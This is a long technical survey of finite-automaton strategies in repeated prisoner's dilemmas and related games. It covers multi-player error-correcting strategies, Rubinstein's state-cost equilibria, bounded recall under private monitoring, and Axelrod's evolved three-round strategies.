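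*Apology* is a persuasive name for the state that follows a mistake. After defecting by accident, Alice cooperates and accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. But the state is also half of the exploiting loop, where she enters it after defecting on purpose and defects again if nobody punishes her. Murase and Baek had explained the same move differently in 2018. Under the rule "Challenge the co-players' naivety", they wrote that the alternation between d and c explains why Alice cooperates after defecting alone. A neutral name, such as "waiting to see whether anyone objects", would suit both the accidental and the deliberate defection.

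The name *Provocation* closely matches the state's arrows. Alice enters the state when both co-players have just cooperated, although she defected alone in that round or the one before. She then defects, and what follows depends on whether the others react. Bookkeeping cannot explain this defection, because she still defects after both co-players cooperate in state 9 and so have done what they owed. The machine has no state for a finished test, so Alice never concludes that her co-players are naive. She repeats the same two moves for as long as they allow it, so "exploitation" fits as well as "test".

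For states 72 and 65, Murase and Baek say only that the players recognise their error and decide to cooperate. Each state is one arrow away from state 0, which supports this account. The bookkeeping version, in which both players owe the third a token, also supports it.

The names therefore help a reader remember the machine, but they don't specify how to play it. Someone told to "apologise after a mistake and then trust again" would play differently from Alice if nobody punished the mistake. Names for whole states also hide that some responses depend on both co-players at once.

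### More players

When Murase and Baek extended CAPRI to any number of players n, they built the strategy from rules instead of searching for it. Its main rules make the bookkeeping explicit. Alice remembers the last 2n − 1 rounds and acts as follows:

- If everyone cooperated in the last round, she cooperates.
- If the last round of full cooperation was earlier but is still in her memory, she counts each player's defections since then. She defects if someone has defected more often than she has, and otherwise cooperates.
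- If she remembers no round of full cooperation, she cooperates only if all players but one cooperated in the last round.
- In all other cases she defects. She also does so under the first two rules if any two players' numbers of defections in her memory differ by n or more.

After a mistake, the players who have defected less often keep defecting until the counts are equal, and then everyone cooperates. A group of n players has to survive n − 1 mistakes, for the same reason that three players have to survive two. The slowest pattern to repair has a new mistake every other round, so Alice must remember 2(n − 1) rounds plus the last round of full cooperation. With three players this makes five rounds, although the ten-state strategy shows that three rounds are enough. A five-round table for three players has 32,768 rows, and a seven-round table for four players has more than 268 million.

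Murase and Baek again treat the rules as internal states and draw them as circles connected by arrows. They had to draw the rule "in all other cases, defect" as two circles, because what can follow it depends on whether the last round of full cooperation is still in memory. The five rules are therefore not states of a finite machine by the merging test, although they describe the strategy more briefly than any machine would.

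With two players, Murase and Baek could test the criteria directly. For three, they first converted the table into an equivalent automaton, which reduced the computation, and the strategy passed all three tests. The four-player case required too much computation for their computers, so they simulated play with random numbers. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, groups using the strategy were in full cooperation 99.9 per cent of the time with two players, 99.7 per cent with three and 97.8 per cent with four.

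Despite these long-run averages, recovery from full defection is very slow. It happens only when n − 1 players cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a probability of about n × e^(n−1). At the same error rate, three players would remain in full defection for about 33 million rounds on average, and four players for about 250 billion. The averages are still good because breakdowns are even rarer than recoveries, but a real group that fell into mutual defection would not get out. Murase and Baek also point out that, for a fixed error rate, the ways for cooperation to break down may multiply faster with group size than the ways for it to return, so the strategy may work only up to a certain group size.

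In simulated populations that played in groups of three, the strategy dominated the 64 one-round strategies at all moderate population sizes and benefits. None of five million randomly chosen five-round strategies had a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players. For pairs, this is guaranteed for every newcomer, but there is no such general guarantee for groups of three. A newcomer would have a better than 1/N chance if it cooperated fully with two users of the strategy and in groups of three newcomers, but ended up in mutual defection when two newcomers met one user. Murase and Baek know of no reason why such a newcomer couldn't exist.

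### Finding equilibria when players can opt out

Machines can also simplify a proof when nobody needs to interpret their states. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, studied public-goods games in which a player may sit out a round for a fixed payoff σ, which is more than each player earns when all defect and less than each earns when all cooperate. Players react only to how many people cooperated, defected and opted out in the last round. With three players there are ten such outcomes and three possible actions, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 deterministic strategies.

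Chen and colleagues show that a machine for any of these strategies needs at most three states, one for each action. If all players use the same strategy and make no mistakes, they always act alike, so the group can only move among full cooperation, full defection and full opting out. Play therefore ends in one of eight patterns, either repeating one of these three outcomes or cycling among them. There are also few situations in which to check whether a player would gain by deviating, so Chen and colleagues could list every equilibrium of this kind that supports cooperation.

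Three families of strategies in the list recover from mistakes and are equilibria under the weakest conditions. One of them, OD-TFT, responds to a single defection with a round in which everyone defects, then a round in which everyone opts out, and then cooperation. Suppose three people play, a contribution costs 1, and the pool grows by a factor r. A player who defects once earns 2r/3, then 0, then σ for opting out, instead of 3(r − 1) for three rounds of cooperation. Defecting gains the player nothing if σ is at most 7r/3 − 3, which a positive σ can satisfy only if r is above 9/7, or about 1.29. The all-or-none strategy punishes for only one round and needs r to be at least 1.5.

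OD-TFT punishes for two rounds although its user remembers only one. The group's last action shows how much of the punishment is over, since full defection marks the end of the first round and full opting out marks the end of the second. In a game with only two actions, a player needs a longer table or an extra state to keep track of this. Here the third action lets every player see it.

In simulations with three players, the three families prevailed in the population more than 96 per cent of the time, though they make up 0.78 per cent of the strategies. When Chen and colleagues removed these families, the cooperation rate fell from about 94 to 71.5 per cent. They also proved that no strategy of this kind can sustain permanent defection as an equilibrium, because any player could do better by opting out.

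## Rubinstein's machine game: what happens when every state has a cost

The strategies described so far use as many states as they need, 14 in the case of CAPRI's complete machine. In Rubinstein's 1986 paper, players prefer to use fewer. Alice and Bob each choose a machine to play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every state in a player's machine slightly lowers that player's payoff each round, whether or not play ever reaches it. The reduction is so small that it only breaks ties, so a player wants the highest average payoff per round and, among the machines that earn it, the one with the fewest states. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because, as in alphabetical order, the second criterion matters only when the first is tied.

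Rubinstein's payoffs differ from the usual ones:

| | Bob plays c | Bob plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays c** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Alice plays d** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The machines read only the co-player's action, and nobody makes mistakes.

### Threats that nobody uses

Two tit for tat players cooperate in every round and earn 2 each, and neither machine ever enters its defecting state. Alice can therefore replace her machine with a one-state machine that always cooperates. Bob's machine still cooperates, so she earns the same 2 with one fewer state. The same is true of two grim trigger players, so neither pair is a Nash equilibrium once states have a cost, however small. If Alice drops her defecting state, Bob's best reply is to defect in every round.

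The restriction to finite machines doesn't cause this, because when states have no cost, finite machines can support any average payoffs that some repeating sequence of profiles produces, as long as each player gets at least 0.

Rubinstein's solution concept, the *semi-perfect equilibrium*, is stricter than Nash equilibrium. It requires that in every round, neither player can gain by switching to another machine while the co-player's machine continues from its current state. A player gains by getting a higher average payoff, or the same payoff with fewer states. In equilibrium, players must therefore use every state again and again, because a player can drop a state once it is no longer needed.

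Two win-stay, lose-shift players who open with d defect together in the first round and cooperate from then on, earning 2 each per round. A one-state machine does worse against this strategy. Always cooperating earns −1 per round, because the co-player's machine never leaves its defecting state, and always defecting earns 0 and 3 in turn, or 1.5 on average. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it is not semi-perfect, because neither player needs the defecting state after the first round.

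### Two restrictions on the cycle

Play between two finite machines ends in a cycle. Rubinstein proves that in a semi-perfect equilibrium neither machine returns to a state before the cycle is complete. Suppose Alice's machine was in the same state in rounds 10 and 13, before the cycle was complete. Bob could then repeat his moves from rounds 10 to 12 for ever, since her machine would respond in the same way each time. If those three rounds paid him more than his average over the cycle, he would do so. If they paid less, the rest of the cycle would pay more than average, and he could repeat that instead. The three rounds must therefore pay exactly his average, which he could earn with a three-state machine. If round 13 is the first time that either machine has returned to a state, Bob's machine has gone through four different states since round 10, so it has at least one state that adds to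 his costs without raising his average.

The players must also change their actions at the same time. Suppose that both cooperate in round 20, and that in round 21 Alice cooperates again while Bob defects. Alice has two states that prescribe c, and she needs both only to keep track of the round. She can delete the later one and use Bob's actions to keep track instead, staying in the first state while he plays c and moving to her state for round 22 when he plays d. The play is the same, and her machine is smaller.

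If neither player ever changes action alone, a cycle can contain only cc and dd, or only cd and dc.

### Why cooperation drops out

Permanent cooperation is easy to rule out. Each player would need just one state, which always cooperates, and the other would then defect.

Cycles that mix cc with dd take a longer argument. Since every state is in regular use, Bob's machine can punish Alice only by jumping to another point in the cycle. If Alice defects in a round of cc, she gets 3 instead of 2, and Bob's machine skips some stretch of the cycle. To deter her, that stretch must pay her more per round than her average over the cycle. It therefore contains a round of cc, and it still pays more than average if we cut it off after its last cc. A defection in that last cc must also make Bob's machine skip a stretch that pays more than average, and we can repeat the argument from there. Because the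 cycle is finite, the chain of stretches eventually returns to a round where an earlier one ended. The stretches between the two visits to that round cover the whole cycle one or more times, so together they must pay exactly the average, which is impossible because each pays more.

That leaves permanent defection and cycles of cd and dc. If dc makes up a share p of the cycle, Alice earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 and Bob earns 3 − 4p. Both must earn more than 0, since a one-state machine that always defects guarantees at least 0, so p lies strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. The possible payoffs are therefore (0, 0) and the points strictly inside the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Together the players earn at most 2, compared with 4 from steady cooperation.

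### A pair of machines that works

The simplest equilibrium with positive payoffs uses the same machine twice. Alice starts in state D and Bob in state C.

| State | Action | Next state if co-player plays c | Next state if co-player plays d |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | d | C | D |
| C | c | D | D |

The profiles alternate between dc and cd, starting with dc, and each player averages 1. The machine differs from tit for tat in one transition, moving from C to D instead of staying in C when the co-player cooperates.

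We can check the equilibrium by comparing what Alice can earn against Bob's machine. If she always defects, his machine stays in D and she gets 0. If she always cooperates, she alternates between 2 and −1, which averages 0.5. If she cooperates when his machine is in D and defects when it is in C, she alternates between −1 and 3, which averages 1. No loop has a higher average, and Alice needs two states to play this one. This holds in every round, so the pair is semi-perfect. If Bob's machine played tit for tat instead, Alice could earn 2 by always cooperating, so she would not keep taking turns.

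State D is worth its cost because Alice uses it both to collect her 3 and to keep defecting if Bob refuses to cooperate when it's his turn. In Rubinstein's model, a threat survives only if the state that carries it out is also used in ordinary play. He compares this with institutions and human abilities, which tend to decay when nobody uses them regularly.

Longer machines divide the gains unequally. With three states each, the players can repeat dc, dc, cd, which gives Alice 5/3 and Bob 1/3.

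### Choosing a machine once and for all

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, dropped the requirement that a machine remain optimal in every round and studied ordinary Nash equilibria. They start from the fact that the best reply to a machine with n states never needs more than n states. Only the co-player's current state matters for planning ahead, so a player needs at most one action for each of those states. Both machines therefore have the same number of states in equilibrium.

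The two kinds of cycle remain, but mutual cooperation is now possible. For example, two players can reach it with win-stay, lose-shift and an opening d. They use the punishing state only once, at the start, but a player without that state can't get past the opening to cooperation. When states are free, the equilibrium payoffs fill a four-sided area with corners (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). When states have even a minute cost, that area shrinks to two line segments that cross at (1, 1), one from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and the other from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

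A state cost that only breaks ties doesn't show how large the cost can get before cooperation fails. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, subtract a real amount λ per state from each player's average payoff. They consider machines that defect for N rounds, then cooperate as long as the co-player does, and return to the start after any deviation. A longer opening lowers a constant defector's payoff but requires more states.

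With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one opening round isn't enough, because a constant defector would alternate between 1 and 5 and average 3, the same as a cooperator. With two opening rounds, the defector averages 7/3. After costs, the cooperator gets 3 − 3λ and the defector 7/3 − λ, so the cooperator does at least as well if λ is at most 1/3. Three opening rounds give the same limit, and no other machine can support cooperation at a higher cost. Taking turns, as in the pair above, can be sustained until λ reaches 1. If the payoff for defecting alone is 3.5 instead of 5, cooperation can be sustained up to a cost of 0.75 per state, but taking turns only up to 0.25.

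In semi-perfect equilibrium, as in Rubinstein's results, no positive cost per state allows steady cooperation. Muhammad and Joseph also prove that, whatever the payoffs, permanent defection is the only equilibrium once a state costs more than the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is 2 with the usual numbers. Between the two limits, they conjecture that nothing outlasts both cooperation and turn-taking. For five sets of payoffs, a complete search of machines with up to two states and a partial search of three-state machines were consistent with this conjecture.

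### Hiding the reused states

In all these results, each player knows which machine the other has chosen. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, let players choose at random among several machines and give each state a small real cost. They prove that, as the cost goes to zero, every payoff pair that gives both players more than permanent defection can again arise in equilibrium. Their proof relies on both changes, since a small real cost without random choice leaves Rubinstein and Abreu's equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Random choice without a real cost adds some payoffs, but nobody knows how many.

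Their equilibrium has three phases. The players first both defect for k³ rounds, where k is large. They then alternate long blocks of cc and dd, and finally repeat a short cycle that gives them their target payoffs. Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business.

To save states, each machine reuses a few small-talk states for the business phase. In those states it has to accept either action from the co-player, so a co-player who knew which states they were could cheat there unpunished. Because each player picks the reused states at random, the other would need a much larger machine to find them, and the extra states would cost more than the cheating would gain. This argument requires each state to have a positive cost. If the number of states only broke ties between equal payoffs, a player would accept any number of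 extra states for a tiny gain.

The machines are huge, though. Hernández and Solan work through an example in which the business cycle has one round of dd, two of cc and three of cd. Their conditions on the cost can be met only if k is above 288, which means machines with about 25 million states. The proof may use more states than necessary, but machines this large are a poor model of players who want to keep things simple. Abreu and Rubinstein had also objected that choosing at random is itself a complicated operation. Hernández and Solan reply that the person who picks the machine need not be the one who runs it. For example, an employer can train a salesperson in one of several routines without the buyer knowing which.

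### Populations of machines

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, ask which machines can persist in a population when rare newcomers use different ones. They find that only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive, which in the prisoner's dilemma means cooperation. One machine that can form a stable population is "tat-for-tit", a version of win-stay, lose-shift that opens with d.

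This result depends on when complexity counts. Binmore and Samuelson first compare how much the old and new machines earn against each other and against themselves, and count states only if those payoffs tie. Suppose a few grim trigger players enter a population of unconditional defectors. Against a defector, a grim trigger player loses one point in the first round and then gets 0 for ever, so both average 0. Grim trigger players average 2 against each other, so under Binmore and Samuelson's rule they spread.

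Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, instead applies the standard definition of evolutionary stability, under which the number of states already matters when the two kinds do equally well against the existing population. Defectors have one state and grim trigger players have two, so the defectors resist invasion. Volij proves that the one-state defector is the only evolutionarily stable machine. Any machine with two or more states can be copied so that the copy goes through the same states whatever its co-player does. The copy plays exactly as the original would against both the original and itself, so the original cannot stop it from invading. But a player does better by defecting against a machine that ignores its co-player's moves. Cooper had earlier found that many payoffs between defection and cooperation could persist under a weaker definition of stability. Volij attributes the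 disagreement to the choice of stability concept, not the size of the cost.

Mistakes can also change the result. Volij mentions that Fudenberg and Maskin found that cooperation was the only stable outcome in a version of the game where players sometimes make mistakes.

### Limits instead of costs

Neyman's players have a fixed maximum number of states, and using them doesn't reduce their payoffs. The limit makes cooperation possible even when both players know which round is the last, where backward induction would otherwise lead to defection in every round.

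Grim trigger shows the simplest version. Suppose the game has T rounds and Alice wants to cooperate until the last round and defect there. As long as Bob cooperates, her machine receives the same input every round, so it needs T states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would never defect. If both players are limited to fewer than T states (but at least two), both playing grim trigger is an equilibrium with Rubinstein's payoffs. Neither can defect in the last round only, and defecting earlier gains one point but loses two in every round that follows. As in Rubinstein's game, the punishing states are never used, but here neither player has a reason to delete them.

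Neyman's 1985 theorem covers much larger machines, including some that could count all T rounds of the game. For any whole number k, if the game is long enough and both limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which players choose their machines at random and their payoffs come within 1/k of those for full cooperation. In the equilibria behind such results, players must remember a random exchange from the start of the game, which leaves them too few states to count the rounds.

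Later versions need to limit only one player, as long as the limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. If both limits grow exponentially at a fast enough rate, the players can do anything they could without limits, and permanent defection is again the only outcome. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, points out that this explanation of cooperation still assumes that players maximise their payoffs and know the whole game. The players don't have to be simple in any everyday sense, since the limits may be very large.

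### What to count

Rubinstein calls his measure of complexity naive and suggests that a better one might include the transitions. His measure covers the effort of running a strategy but not of finding a good one. Counting states does have a strong theoretical basis, because Kalai and Stanford showed that the number of states equals the number of different plans a strategy can prescribe for the rest of the game. But Rubinstein's conclusion about cooperation depends on the kind of machine. If actions belong to transitions instead of states, grim trigger still has two states and still fails, but tit for tat has only one, so there is no unused state to drop. No reply to tit for tat earns more than 2 on average, so two players using it form a semi-perfect equilibrium with full cooperation.

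Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, include transitions in the complexity measure, which makes matters worse for cooperation. Muhammad and Joseph summarise the result as the players choosing an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent defection. The turn-taking pair shows why. Its machine has three different transitions, D to C, D to D and C to D. Bob could drop the one from D to D and alternate whatever Alice does. His machine would be simpler, and play would not change as long as she takes her turns. But that transition was his only response to a refusal, and without it Alice earns more by always defecting. Counting transitions in effect penalises monitoring the co-player, which makes no difference to play in equilibrium.

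Another option is to measure a strategy's complexity by how many past rounds it must recall instead of how many states it has. The two measures can rank strategies in opposite orders. A limit of ten rounds allows machines with up to about a million states, one for each possible history of that length. The same limit excludes Ben-Porath's four-state machine, which punishes a defection in the first round for ever but forgives later ones.

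Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, study how limited recall affects games with three players. In their example, two players each choose between two actions. The third picks one of two combinations of those actions and loses 1 if the pair plays it. The third player loses 1/4 per round on average if the other two choose independently at random, and 1/2 if they can coordinate secretly. Two players who remember k rounds can follow a joint sequence too long for a player with limited memory to detect the pattern. An earlier result by Peretz shows that in some games this works even if the third player remembers several times as many rounds. Bavly and Peretz prove that the pair's advantage shrinks towards zero as the ratio of the third player's recall to the pair's grows. They extend the result to limits on the number of states.

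The length of recall therefore affects how severely players can punish each other, and so which payoffs they can sustain. This effect is absent in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, because a player who defects in every round holds the co-player to the lowest payoff possible, however much either remembers.

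## Private signals: when a short memory does better than a lasting state

Alice's machine can stay in a state that records "Bob once defected" for the rest of the game. This helps her only if Bob's machine is in a matching state. In the games so far it nearly always has been, because both players could see every action. In other games, each player sees only a noisy signal of what happened, and the two signals may differ slightly. A lasting state can then keep the players at odds forever, whereas players who look back only a few rounds soon agree again.

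### Public, private and almost-public signals

Suppose Alice and Bob own a business together. Each month, each of them works hard (c) or shirks (d), and neither can see what the other does. They learn only whether the month's result was good or bad. Luck plays a part, so either result can follow any pair of choices. Monitoring is *public* if both see the same result and *private* if each sees a result of their own, so that Alice may see a good one in a month when Bob sees a bad one.

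Mailath and Morris study the case in between, *almost-public* monitoring. The chance that all players see a given signal must be close to that signal's chance in some game with public signals, and a player who sees the signal must be nearly certain that the others saw it too. The signal can still be a poor guide to what people did, as long as players rarely see different signals.

One machine can represent all the players' strategies, with an action for each player in each state. Its transition function takes the signal as input instead of anyone's actions. The players are always in the same state when signals are public, but when signals are private, each player runs a separate copy of the machine on their own signals, and the resulting *private states* can differ.

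Alice's private state determines her action, but whether that action is wise depends on Bob's state. She has to guess his state from everything she has seen, including signals that her machine no longer uses.

### Two machines that differ in one arrow

The two machines below have the same two states and start in C. One is grim trigger, adapted to signals. The other depends only on the last signal, cooperating after a good one and defecting after a bad one.

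| State | Action | After a bad signal | After a good signal: grim trigger | After a good signal: last-signal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (start) | c | D | C | C |
| D | d | D | D | C |

Mailath and Morris use the same payoffs as Rubinstein. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose the chance of a good signal is 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.4 if only one does and 0.2 if neither does, and each player values a payoff in the next round at 80 per cent of the same payoff now.

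With public signals, both machines are then strict equilibria, meaning that in every state the prescribed action gives a strictly higher payoff than the alternative. The last-signal machine also has a higher average discounted payoff, 1.64 against 1.43 for grim trigger, under which a single unlucky signal ends cooperation permanently.

Suppose the signals are now private and, whatever one player sees, there is one chance in a thousand that the other saw the opposite. Both players use grim trigger. Alice sees a bad signal in the first round, so she moves to state D and defects. Bob almost certainly saw a bad signal too, but there is one chance in a thousand that he saw a good one and is still cooperating.

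Suppose she then sees one good signal after another. While she defects, a good signal has a probability of 0.4 if Bob is cooperating and 0.2 if he is defecting, so each one doubles the odds that he is still in state C. She should believe he is in state C with a probability of about 34 per cent after nine good signals and about 51 per cent after ten.

If Bob is still in state C, Alice would get 1.43 by restarting grim trigger and 0.88 by defecting for ever. If he is in state D, she would get −0.29 by restarting and 0 by defecting. Restarting is therefore better once she puts the chance that he is in state C above 35 per cent, which she does after the tenth good signal. Her machine keeps her in state D regardless, so grim trigger is no longer a best reply to itself.

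Such a run of signals is very rare, but it can happen, and that is enough to break the equilibrium. Making the signals agree more often only lengthens the run required. If the players disagree only once in a million rounds, Alice needs 20 good signals instead of ten.

The last-signal machine doesn't have this problem. After a bad signal, the chance that Bob is in state C is 0.1 per cent, whatever Alice saw before. With these numbers, she would gain by cooperating only if that chance were above about 25 per cent. After a good signal, she can be 99.9 per cent sure that he is cooperating. If the two see different signals, their states differ until they next see the same signal, which is nearly always one round later.

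### Why bounded recall survives and lasting states do not

Both cases are instances of general theorems. Mailath and Morris prove that if a strict equilibrium with public signals has bounded recall, so that the last L signals fix everyone's action, the same behaviour is still an equilibrium in every game whose private signals are close enough to the public one. Whatever a player has seen, the others have almost certainly seen the same last L signals and are in the same state. Because the equilibrium is strict, the prescribed action is better than any other by a margin, so a small enough doubt about the others doesn't change the best choice. Mailath and Morris (1999), in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, had already shown this for private signals that take the same values as the public one. The later version also lets players see finer details.

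(A short memory doesn't by itself repair cooperation. Two tit for tat players still end up alternating after a single misreading.)

The negative theorem applies to *separating* finite machines. A machine is separating if, for some infinite sequence of signals, two different starting states never merge and each player's actions from those two starts differ infinitely often. Grim trigger is separating because an endless run of good signals keeps its two states apart. A separating strict equilibrium with public signals is no longer an equilibrium in any game with nearly public signals, provided that at least one player's private signals are "rich" enough.

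The proof generalises Alice's run of good signals. In a finite machine, states that never merge must eventually go round a loop, the same kind of loop that prevents a history table from copying a machine. For one trip round the loop, Mailath and Morris choose private signals that are slightly more likely if the other players are in the wrong state. Each trip multiplies the odds of a mismatch by at least some fixed factor greater than one, so after enough trips, a player who began with even a slight doubt is nearly certain of a mismatch.

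The smaller Alice's initial doubt, the longer the history needed for it to grow, and over a long history she might lose track of how Bob's state has changed. The loop also solves this problem because its length is fixed, so one can choose the loop first and then work out how close to public the signals must be.

The richness of the signals matters because a good result isn't always evidence that the other player is cooperating. Suppose that while Alice defects, a good result has a chance of 0.3 if Bob is cooperating and 0.4 if he is defecting. A run of good results then makes her more confident that he is defecting, and grim trigger remains an equilibrium if the players can see only "good" or "bad". But suppose she can also tell excellent results from merely good ones, and an excellent result has a chance of 0.2 if Bob is cooperating and 0.1 if he is defecting. Her machine treats the two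 alike, but each excellent result doubles the odds that he is cooperating, as before. Giving a player more information can therefore destroy an equilibrium.

The two theorems leave a small gap, since a machine can have unlimited recall without being separating. Mailath and Morris give an example with four states, two of which prescribe the same action for as long as one signal keeps coming. This machine also fails, and they know of no machine in the gap that succeeds.

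Phelan and Skrzypacz (2015), in *Recall and private monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that signals are almost public. Alice's best behaviour depends only on her beliefs about Bob's state, which depend on where she started and what she has seen. If her machine has a loop that keeps two states apart, going round it many times from either state leaves her with almost the same beliefs. Yet the two states call for different behaviour, and the two behaviours can't both be best by a clear margin. The argument requires that play can get from any combination of the players' states to any other in some fixed number of rounds, so that the starting point eventually stops affecting beliefs.

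One strategy that fails with private signals comes from a well-known model of cartels. Two firms produce little in a "reward" state and a lot in a "punishment" state, and the market price moves them between the two. A high price keeps them in the reward state, but only a low price, a sign that both have produced a lot, brings them back from the punishment state. A high price leaves either state unchanged, which creates a loop. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti showed in 1986 that with a public price the firms can do no better with symmetric strategies. Phelan and Skrzypacz show that if each firm sees its own price, this machine can't give the firms clear incentives at every point, however closely the two prices agree.

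There are exceptions. Two people who want to meet can alternate between the ballet and the hockey whatever happens. Their starting state affects play forever, but no signal changes what either believes about the other, so they stay coordinated.

### What lies outside the theorems

Mailath and Morris consider strict equilibria in games where the players can't talk to each other. If Alice and Bob could compare results each month, they could correct a mismatch directly, and Mailath and Morris take their findings as a sign of how much public communication matters. They also considered repairing a machine only after the rare histories that cause trouble, but this seems to require further changes elsewhere.

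Random choice offers another solution. Mailath and Morris describe an equilibrium that Sekiguchi constructed in 1997 for players who observe each other's actions almost perfectly, with independent errors. Grim trigger alone fails there because Alice, expecting Bob to cooperate, would treat a bad signal as a misreading and not punish him. In Sekiguchi's equilibrium, each player starts by secretly choosing at random between grim trigger and permanent defection. A bad signal may then mean that Bob has been defecting all along, which makes punishment worthwhile. This works if players aren't too patient. For more patient players, Sekiguchi splits the rounds into several interleaved games, each with its own state.

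Other researchers build equilibria in which players are indifferent between their actions at every point, so their beliefs don't matter. Critics object that players then have to randomise differently after histories that leave them equally well off, though they have no reason of their own to do so. Private signals do rule out some simple ways of sustaining cooperation, but Sugaya (2012) proved that with enough private signals, patient players can in general reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the worst the others can force on them.

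### The price of a short memory

A short memory can also be a disadvantage, even when signals are public. In the worked example, the last-signal machine is an equilibrium only if players value the next round at between 59 and 91 per cent of the current one. Above that range, a player in state D would rather cooperate, because cooperating raises the chance of a good signal from 20 to 40 per cent. Grim trigger is an equilibrium at any value above 53 per cent.

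Mailath and Olszewski cite a more serious case from Cole and Kocherlakota (2005). In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals, if players must always act alike, equilibrium payoffs collapse when recall is bounded, however long it is. With unlimited recall, the players could do better.

Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, attribute the collapse to the rule that players act alike, to signals that can't show who deviated, or to both. They prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that patient players can sustain almost any reasonable payoffs in equilibrium. Their players have finite memory, see signals that distinguish every combination of actions, and can all watch the same random draw. In their construction, the memory has to grow without limit as players become more patient.

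If players see every action, bounded recall costs very little. Mailath and Olszewski prove a folk theorem for this case with a neat device, the announcement round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could work like this:

1. Alice and Bob follow a fixed ten-round pattern, such as nine rounds of taking turns to defect and a tenth in which both cooperate.
2. If anyone departs from the pattern, both defect for the rest of the ten rounds, including the tenth.
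3. In the next ten rounds, they follow the pattern again only if both cooperated in the tenth round. Otherwise they defect throughout.

The punishment lasts for ever, as with grim trigger, but nobody has to remember the original offence. The players announce it again every ten rounds by defecting, so the last ten rounds always contain the information they need. Alice can't end her own punishment by cooperating in the tenth round, because Bob will defect. With patient players, such patterns can produce payoffs as close as one likes to any feasible payoffs that give both players more than mutual defection.

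The players do need to know the date to tell which round is the announcement. Mailath and Olszewski show that without it, a strategy that punishes departures from turn-taking for two rounds can fail, because a player can steer the last few rounds until they look like ordinary turn-taking and so cut the punishment short. Players don't need the date if they have a large enough choice of actions. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian prove a folk theorem with only one round of memory for such games, where a single action can encode the entire history.

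One round of memory can also be enough when players have few actions. *Restricted Feedback in Long Term Relationships* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2011) studies a seller who faces a new buyer each round and is tempted to deliver poor quality. Each buyer knows only the last signal about the seller's performance. If the seller is patient enough, the possible equilibrium payoffs are the same as when buyers know every past signal. Otherwise, the only equilibrium repeats the outcome of a single sale.

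The number of states is a poor guide to whether a strategy survives private signals. Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that if a machine with D states has bounded recall, its recall is at most D − 1 rounds. The count therefore limits how long the window can be, but it doesn't show whether there is one. Grim trigger and the last-signal machine both have two states, but only the last-signal machine survives private signals. The announcement strategy needs 20 states, two for each of the ten rounds, with and without punishment. It also survives if the players see nearly every action correctly and nearly always see the same thing. Survival depends on how far back the players have to look, because a longer window gives their records more chances to differ.

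## Evolved strategies: computer searches over tables and over machines

Murase and Baek could check every three-round table because their criteria apply to each table on its own, without opponents. To find the strategy that scores highest against a particular set of opponents, a researcher has to play the games, and there are far too many strategies to try them all. Since the 1980s, many researchers have used a genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland modelled on biological evolution. The algorithm cuts up, recombines and randomly alters strings of symbols. The researcher therefore has to decide how a string represents a strategy before the search begins, and this choice, the *encoding*, affects what the search finds.

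### Axelrod's seventy letters

In *Evolving New Strategies*, Axelrod (2001) reports a search of the three-round tables that he first published in 1987. He wrote each strategy as a string of 70 letters, each C or D. Sixty-four of the letters each give the action for one row of the table. The other six describe three imaginary rounds before the game, which determine the row the player uses first, just as a starting state determines where a machine begins. There are 2^70 such strings, or about 1.2 × 10^21.

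The search ran as follows:

1. Draw 20 strings at random.
2. Let each one play 151 rounds against each of eight fixed opponents, and average its scores.
3. Allot matings by score. An average string gets one, a string one standard deviation above the average gets two, and a string one standard deviation below gets none.
4. Pair the parents at random. Cut both strings at the same place and swap the pieces, so that each of two offspring has letters from both parents. This is called crossover, and it happened about once per string.
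5. Change an occasional letter at random, on average one for every two strings. Then go back to step 2 with the offspring.

The eight opponents came from Axelrod's second tournament. He chose them because a strategy's scores against them account for 98 per cent of the variation in its score against the whole field. He made 40 runs of 50 generations each, and each run tested at most 1,000 strings.

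In most runs, the typical evolved player did about as well as tit for tat and behaved much like it, making the same choice 95 per cent of the time. To see what had evolved, Axelrod looked for letters that nearly all the successful strings shared. He found five, and gave each a name:

| Axelrod's name | Last three rounds, oldest first | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Don't rock the boat | cc, cc, cc | c |
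| Be provocable | cc, cc, cd | d |
| Accept an apology | dc, cd, cc | c |
| Forget | cd, cc, cc | c |
| Accept a rut | dd, dd, dd | d |

These entries agree with tit for tat, but they also agree with TFT-ATFT, CAPRI and the one-round table for grim trigger, so the five letters alone can't identify the strategy. The 95 per cent figure is much better evidence of similarity to tit for tat.

In two of the rows, "accept an apology" and "forget", the player has cooperated straight after a defection by the co-player, which a tit for tat player never does except by mistake. Axelrod's players made no mistakes, so evolved players who used those rows must have let a defection pass or started from an imaginary history that contained one.

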